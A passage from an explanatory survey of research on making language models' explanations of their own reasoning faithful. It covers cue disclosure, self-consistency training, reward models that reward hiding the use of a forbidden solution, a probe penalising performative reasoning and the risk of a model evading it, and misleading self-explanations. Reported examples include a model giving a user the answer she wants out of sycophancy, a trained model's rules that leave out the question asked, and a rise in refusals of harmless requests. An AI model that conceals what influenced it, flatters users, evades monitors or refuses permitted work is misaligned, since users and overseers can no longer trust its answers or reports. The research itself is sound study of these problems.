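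5. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. Examples count for more or less depending on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone.

The method discourages the model from hiding that it followed the cue, but not from following it. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to have eaten a donut her husband was saving, and said she thought it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with her and argued that the matter was minor. After training, it still gave the answer she wanted, but it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally call it wrong, and added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

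The score for cues is the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity, which Xiong and colleagues also multiplied. It rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions. On SNLI, the set of paired sentences on which e-SNLI is based, the simulator detected 12 percent of the influenced answers before training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 percent. A simulator that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

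When the altered question did not involve a cue, the gains were much smaller, with the simulator's accuracy rising by about 2 points. Another model wrote these questions by changing the originals, for example to ask for the least of something instead of the most. The reasoning had become more useful on two of the four sets, while on the other two the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. There was no improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

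Cues that argued against an option, such as a fake comment in the prompt marking it as incorrect, were also difficult. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53 to 57 on these cues, compared with 34 to 72 on cues that favored an option. Hase and Potts suspect the cause is language models' known difficulty with negation.

Rewriting worked better than reinforcement learning alone. It reached a score of 78 in about two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On new cues, rewriting scored 81 and reinforcement learning about 67. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words, but rewriting left the length almost unchanged. Rewriting's advantage makes sense if the model rarely admits to following a cue, because rewriting supplies these admissions, while reinforcement learning can strengthen only those the model already makes.

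Prompting models to reason faithfully helped much less than training them to. With the best prompt, which described the test, Qwen3-235B still scored 25 points below the trained version.

### Matching what a model says about itself to what it does

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model according to how well its general statements about its own behavior agree with how it acts in a separate context. Training can change either the statements or the behavior to improve the agreement.

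Their first experiment used imaginary coins. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce sequences of flips for 100 named coins with different biases, but told it the bias of only 50. For 40 of the others, they then rewarded the model for stating a probability of heads, p, that predicted its own flips. If it had produced h heads and t tails, the reward was

$$\frac{h \log p + t \log(1-p)}{h+t}$$

After 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores −0.61 and stating 0.3 scores −0.95, so the more accurate description gets the higher score. The calculation uses the model's own flips, not the true bias.

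The last ten coins were not used in this training. For these coins, agreement between the biases the model stated and its actual flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than stating the average every time. A model that had been told the bias of every coin except these ten reached 0.62. The improvement is some of the best evidence that such training can teach more than specific disclosures. The prompt contained only the coin's name, so the model had to use something it had learned from producing the flips.

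The second experiment was about refusals. The model stated a rule for a category of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and separately responded to a request in that category. Eight versions of the same model, each following a different ethical theory, then judged whether the response complied with the rule. Pres and colleagues used judges who disagreed about ethics so that they would agree on compliance only when the rule was precise.

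Two tests of the model's rules used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took no part in training. In the first, Gemini read a rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The model refused 36 percent of these requests before it was trained on its explanations and 92 percent afterward. In the second, Gemini predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests. The untrained model's rules made these predictions slightly less accurate than having no rule, while the trained model's rules eliminated 81 percent of the errors.

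Training the behavior instead made the model safer but no easier to predict. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15 to 0.5 percent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 percent. Gemini's predictions were worse with the model's rules than without any rule.

A model's description can also match its behavior when the description is uninformative. In early versions, the model often ended up stating that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. Pres and colleagues prevented this by requiring the model to name what it would and would not write and by adding rewards and penalties to keep its rules and behavior from drifting.

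Some of the final rules still reveal little. When asked how it handled requests about AI capabilities and human control over AI, the trained model answered with the rule that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe suicide methods. It then wrote a policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's priorities. All eight judges found this consistent with the rule, which was true but didn't address the subject of the question.

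Such rules may also inflate the 92 percent figure. If a rule mentions only extreme harms, the requests Gemini writes from it will probably be extreme too, and most chat models would refuse them. The experiment then shows that the model's behavior matches its stated boundary, but not that the rule describes the difficult cases near that boundary.

### When a reward model encourages concealment

Many developers train chat models with a reward model, which reads a response and predicts how much people would like it. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows how this can reward a model for hiding what it did. In the paper's "Math Book" task, the prompt contains an algebra problem, its solution and an instruction not to use the solution. A response scores highest if it gives the correct answer without mentioning that it used the solution. The reward model can't detect whether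 the chat model used the solution, so a response that conceals this scores as well as an honest derivation.

In the other task, BiasQA, the model must choose a pronoun in a sentence about, say, a toolmaker, without relying on gender stereotypes about professions. For both tasks, Ferreira and colleagues measured how often responses were unfaithful. They counted a response as unfaithful if the model gave the correct answer only when the prompt included the solution, or the stereotypical answer only when it included the profession, and did not acknowledge using that information.

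Their remedy is to give the reward model the result of an intervention. They remove the solution or replace the profession with a neutral word, then run the model again. If the answer changes, they add a disclaimer to the original response before the reward model scores it, stating that the response used the solution or relied on stereotypes. In a stricter version, they add the disclaimer only if the original answer was correct or stereotypical and the new one is not.

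The table shows the percentage of unfaithful responses from Llama 3.1 8B before and after DPO training on response pairs ranked by the larger of the two reward models.

| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| Disclaimer if the answer changed | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| Disclaimer, stricter version | 23.6 | 12.3 |

On BiasQA, ordinary training made concealment more common, and either form of the remedy more than reversed the increase. On Math Book, only the stricter version helped, and only slightly. Adding the disclaimer to every response had almost no effect when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several responses, so the benefit depends on which responses get the disclaimer.

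The remedy mainly discourages using the forbidden information rather than directly rewarding honesty. The disclaimer appears whether or not the model has already admitted using the information, so admitting it brings no advantage over concealing it. On BiasQA, the effect of naming the profession on the model's answers fell by nearly half, and acknowledgments became somewhat more common. In a preliminary test, models trained on Math Book answered software questions whose solutions were in the prompt. The remedy reduced their reliance on the solutions in some comparisons, but they acknowledged this reliance about as rarely as before.

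### Training against a detector

Running a model again for every rollout is expensive, so it is tempting to train a detector that predicts what the intervention would show. ProFIL, from Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, does this for reasoning written after the model could already have answered. It starts from the early answering test. Let F(x, y₁…ₜ) be the answer to question x after t steps of reasoning, and a* the correct answer. The commitment point is the first step at which the two agree:

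$$c = \min\{\, t : F(x, y_{1 \dots t}) = a^{*} \,\}$$

Every later step counts as performative. Parekh and Goyal label the steps of many rollouts this way and train a probe to predict the labels. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text.

During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model processes each rollout, and the probe reads that copy's activations. If the average predicted probability that the steps are performative, p̄, reaches a threshold τ, the rollout loses its reward:

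$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \bar p < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its advantage also becomes zero, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages it. The threshold was 0.2 for programming and 0.5 for the other tasks.

| Test | Flagged as performative, ordinary GRPO | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
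| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| ToolUse (choosing tools) | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal summarize this as a reduction of 11 to 100 percent, but the 100 percent is a fall from three flagged rollouts to none, out of 500. Only the result on LiveCodeBench is clearly larger than chance variation. Accuracy there was lower by four problems out of 131 at the end of training. The paper's headline accuracy gain on this test, from 30 to 37 percent, compares the best accuracy each version reached during training. Each condition had only one training run.

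A penalty for long responses did not have the same effect. It shortened the reasoning on LiveCodeBench but raised the flagged share to 37.4 percent. The probe was therefore detecting something other than length, often the model restarting a finished solution under a new heading.

Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it. If the probe read the activations of the model being trained, the model might learn to change those activations so that the probe missed its performative steps. Using the frozen copy prevents this, because training can affect the copy's activations only by changing the text it processes. The model could still learn to write performative text that produces activations in the frozen copy like those produced by useful reasoning.

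Parekh and Goyal looked for signs of evasion. On LiveCodeBench, they applied the early answering test to rollouts from the trained model, and the probe still separated performative from other reasoning perfectly, which is surprising because it had been slightly less accurate on the original model's rollouts. GPT-4.1, which was not shown the probe's scores, judged 73 of 100 rollouts faithful after ProFIL, compared with 49 after ordinary training. But a judge comparing pairs of LiveCodeBench rollouts found the one from ordinary training more padded only 57 percent of the time. Together, these checks make large-scale evasion unlikely in this experiment, but longer or stronger training could have a different result.

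The method also removes only some kinds of unfaithful text. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that the commitment point shows when a correct answer becomes available, not whether the earlier reasoning produced it. If a model infers the racket from the tennis court before it writes anything, ProFIL discourages a long rationale but does not discourage one false sentence about the man's hand.

### Explanations that mislead strong observers

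All of these methods test models mostly on the kind of influence they were trained on. *Would this change your answer?* instead looks for influences that nobody planted. An AI agent finds odd behavior in a model's ordinary responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

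The researchers used thousands of such investigations to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behavior. The models learned to state the causes and to describe the edits that would confirm them. The training was supervised, using explanations derived from interventions, and did not use reinforcement learning to reward faithfulness.

The trained explanations helped the weakest of the five observer models but misled the strongest, which predicted the effects of new edits better without an explanation. According to the paper, the trained models confidently named specific edits, but those edits often did not have the stated effect. A strong observer could already predict well from the original exchange, so a wrong explanation was more likely to hurt its predictions than a right one was to improve them.

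The models also had to explain answers to questions that contained a hint. The answer always agreed with the hint, but the hint had caused it only half of the time, so a model could not succeed by mentioning the hint whenever the answer matched. The table shows how often each model named the hint as a cause, before and after training.

| Model and hint | Hint mattered, before and after | Hint did not matter, before and after |
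|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1%, 84% | 1%, 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, cues in MMLU questions | 9%, 59% | 1%, 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0%, 61% | 0%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cues in MMLU questions | 38%, 70% | 3%, 29% |

After training, the smaller model attributed its answers to the hint about equally often whether or not the hint had affected them, so its explanations gave almost no information about the cause. The larger model did distinguish the two cases, though it wrongly attributed its answer to the hint about three times in ten.

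These results show that a model can learn to write detailed explanations in the language of experiments and still mislead a careful reader. They don't directly refute rewards for faithfulness, because the training explanations were sometimes incomplete or wrong, and the models learned to imitate them instead of being scored on the result of a new intervention. The hints were also quite unlike the long, messy conversations used in training.

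### General self-report or a list of disclosures?

The trained models usually also disclose new influences of a kind they were trained on. Hase and Potts trained a model to disclose six cues, and it also disclosed six others. Training on one dataset also helped on three more. But they found no transfer between cues and ordinary changes to a question, and Cheah and colleagues found little transfer between opinions and random words. This matters because a user normally does not know which kind of influence to worry about.

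Developers would not anticipate many of the influences on a model's answers. In one example from *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 television shows and wrote that it did so because the show was a hit. It chose the show in all 30 responses when the show came first in the list, but in only four of 30 when it came last. A model that has learned to disclose the influence of a professor's opinion has had no training in disclosing the influence of list order.

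Training models to predict their behavior generalized better than training them to explain it. In the same study, the two Qwen models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behavior. They improved on new investigations, on conversations from a different source and on questions with hints, although none of their training targeted hints. On new investigations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had not been trained this way.

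However, this was not evidence of self-knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models may have learned general patterns in each other's behavior that any observer could learn. Accurate predictions are useful whatever their source, but training that teaches only such patterns gives no reason to trust a model's account of an influence that outside observers have never noticed.

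The work of Cheah and colleagues also suggests that better prediction need not lead to better explanations, because their supervised models could predict influences that their explanations left out. So the evidence so far favors training models to disclose known kinds of influence over expecting them to report their influences in general. The coins in *Self-CTRL* are a partial exception, but their descriptions all had the same simple form.

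### Cost, drift and images

These experiments need modest computing power by the standards of large developers. Cheah and colleagues needed about 60 hours per model on one consumer graphics card. A training run on refusal rules in *Self-CTRL* took about 24 hours on one H100, a data-center chip. The eight runs in *Drop the Act*, including the ordinary runs used for comparison, took about 480 H100-hours in total. Hase and Potts describe a small version of their experiment that costs about $6 and takes two and a half hours. Finding the causes of unplanned behavior is more expensive. Each full investigation in *Would this change your answer?* cost $1 to $2, and the training sets contained more than 20,000 investigations in a cheaper form.

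Rewarding faithfulness may also reduce accuracy. Hase and Potts usually saw accuracy fall by 1 or 2 points, and they think a reward for correct answers could prevent this. Cheah and colleagues did not measure the effect on accuracy.

A harder problem is that training changes the behavior that the explanations are supposed to describe. *Would this change your answer?* added a penalty to keep the trained model's ordinary responses close to the original's. The penalty worked, so the old labels still applied, but the model did not get better at predicting its own behavior. Repeating the interventions throughout training would keep the labels current, but it would require many more runs.

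All of these experiments used text. The closest methods for images, such as the reward in *Evidence-RL* and FaithTwI's selection of questions where a crop helps, encourage the model to use visual evidence. They do not score whether a rationale names the evidence that changed the answer.

Adapting the reward of Cheah and colleagues to images would mean removing an object instead of inserting a word. Unlike inserting a word, which leaves the rest of a question intact, editing a picture can alter other details. In the earlier study of image edits, some answers changed even when the editor removed nothing. In training, each of those changes would have rewarded the model for naming an object that had no effect.
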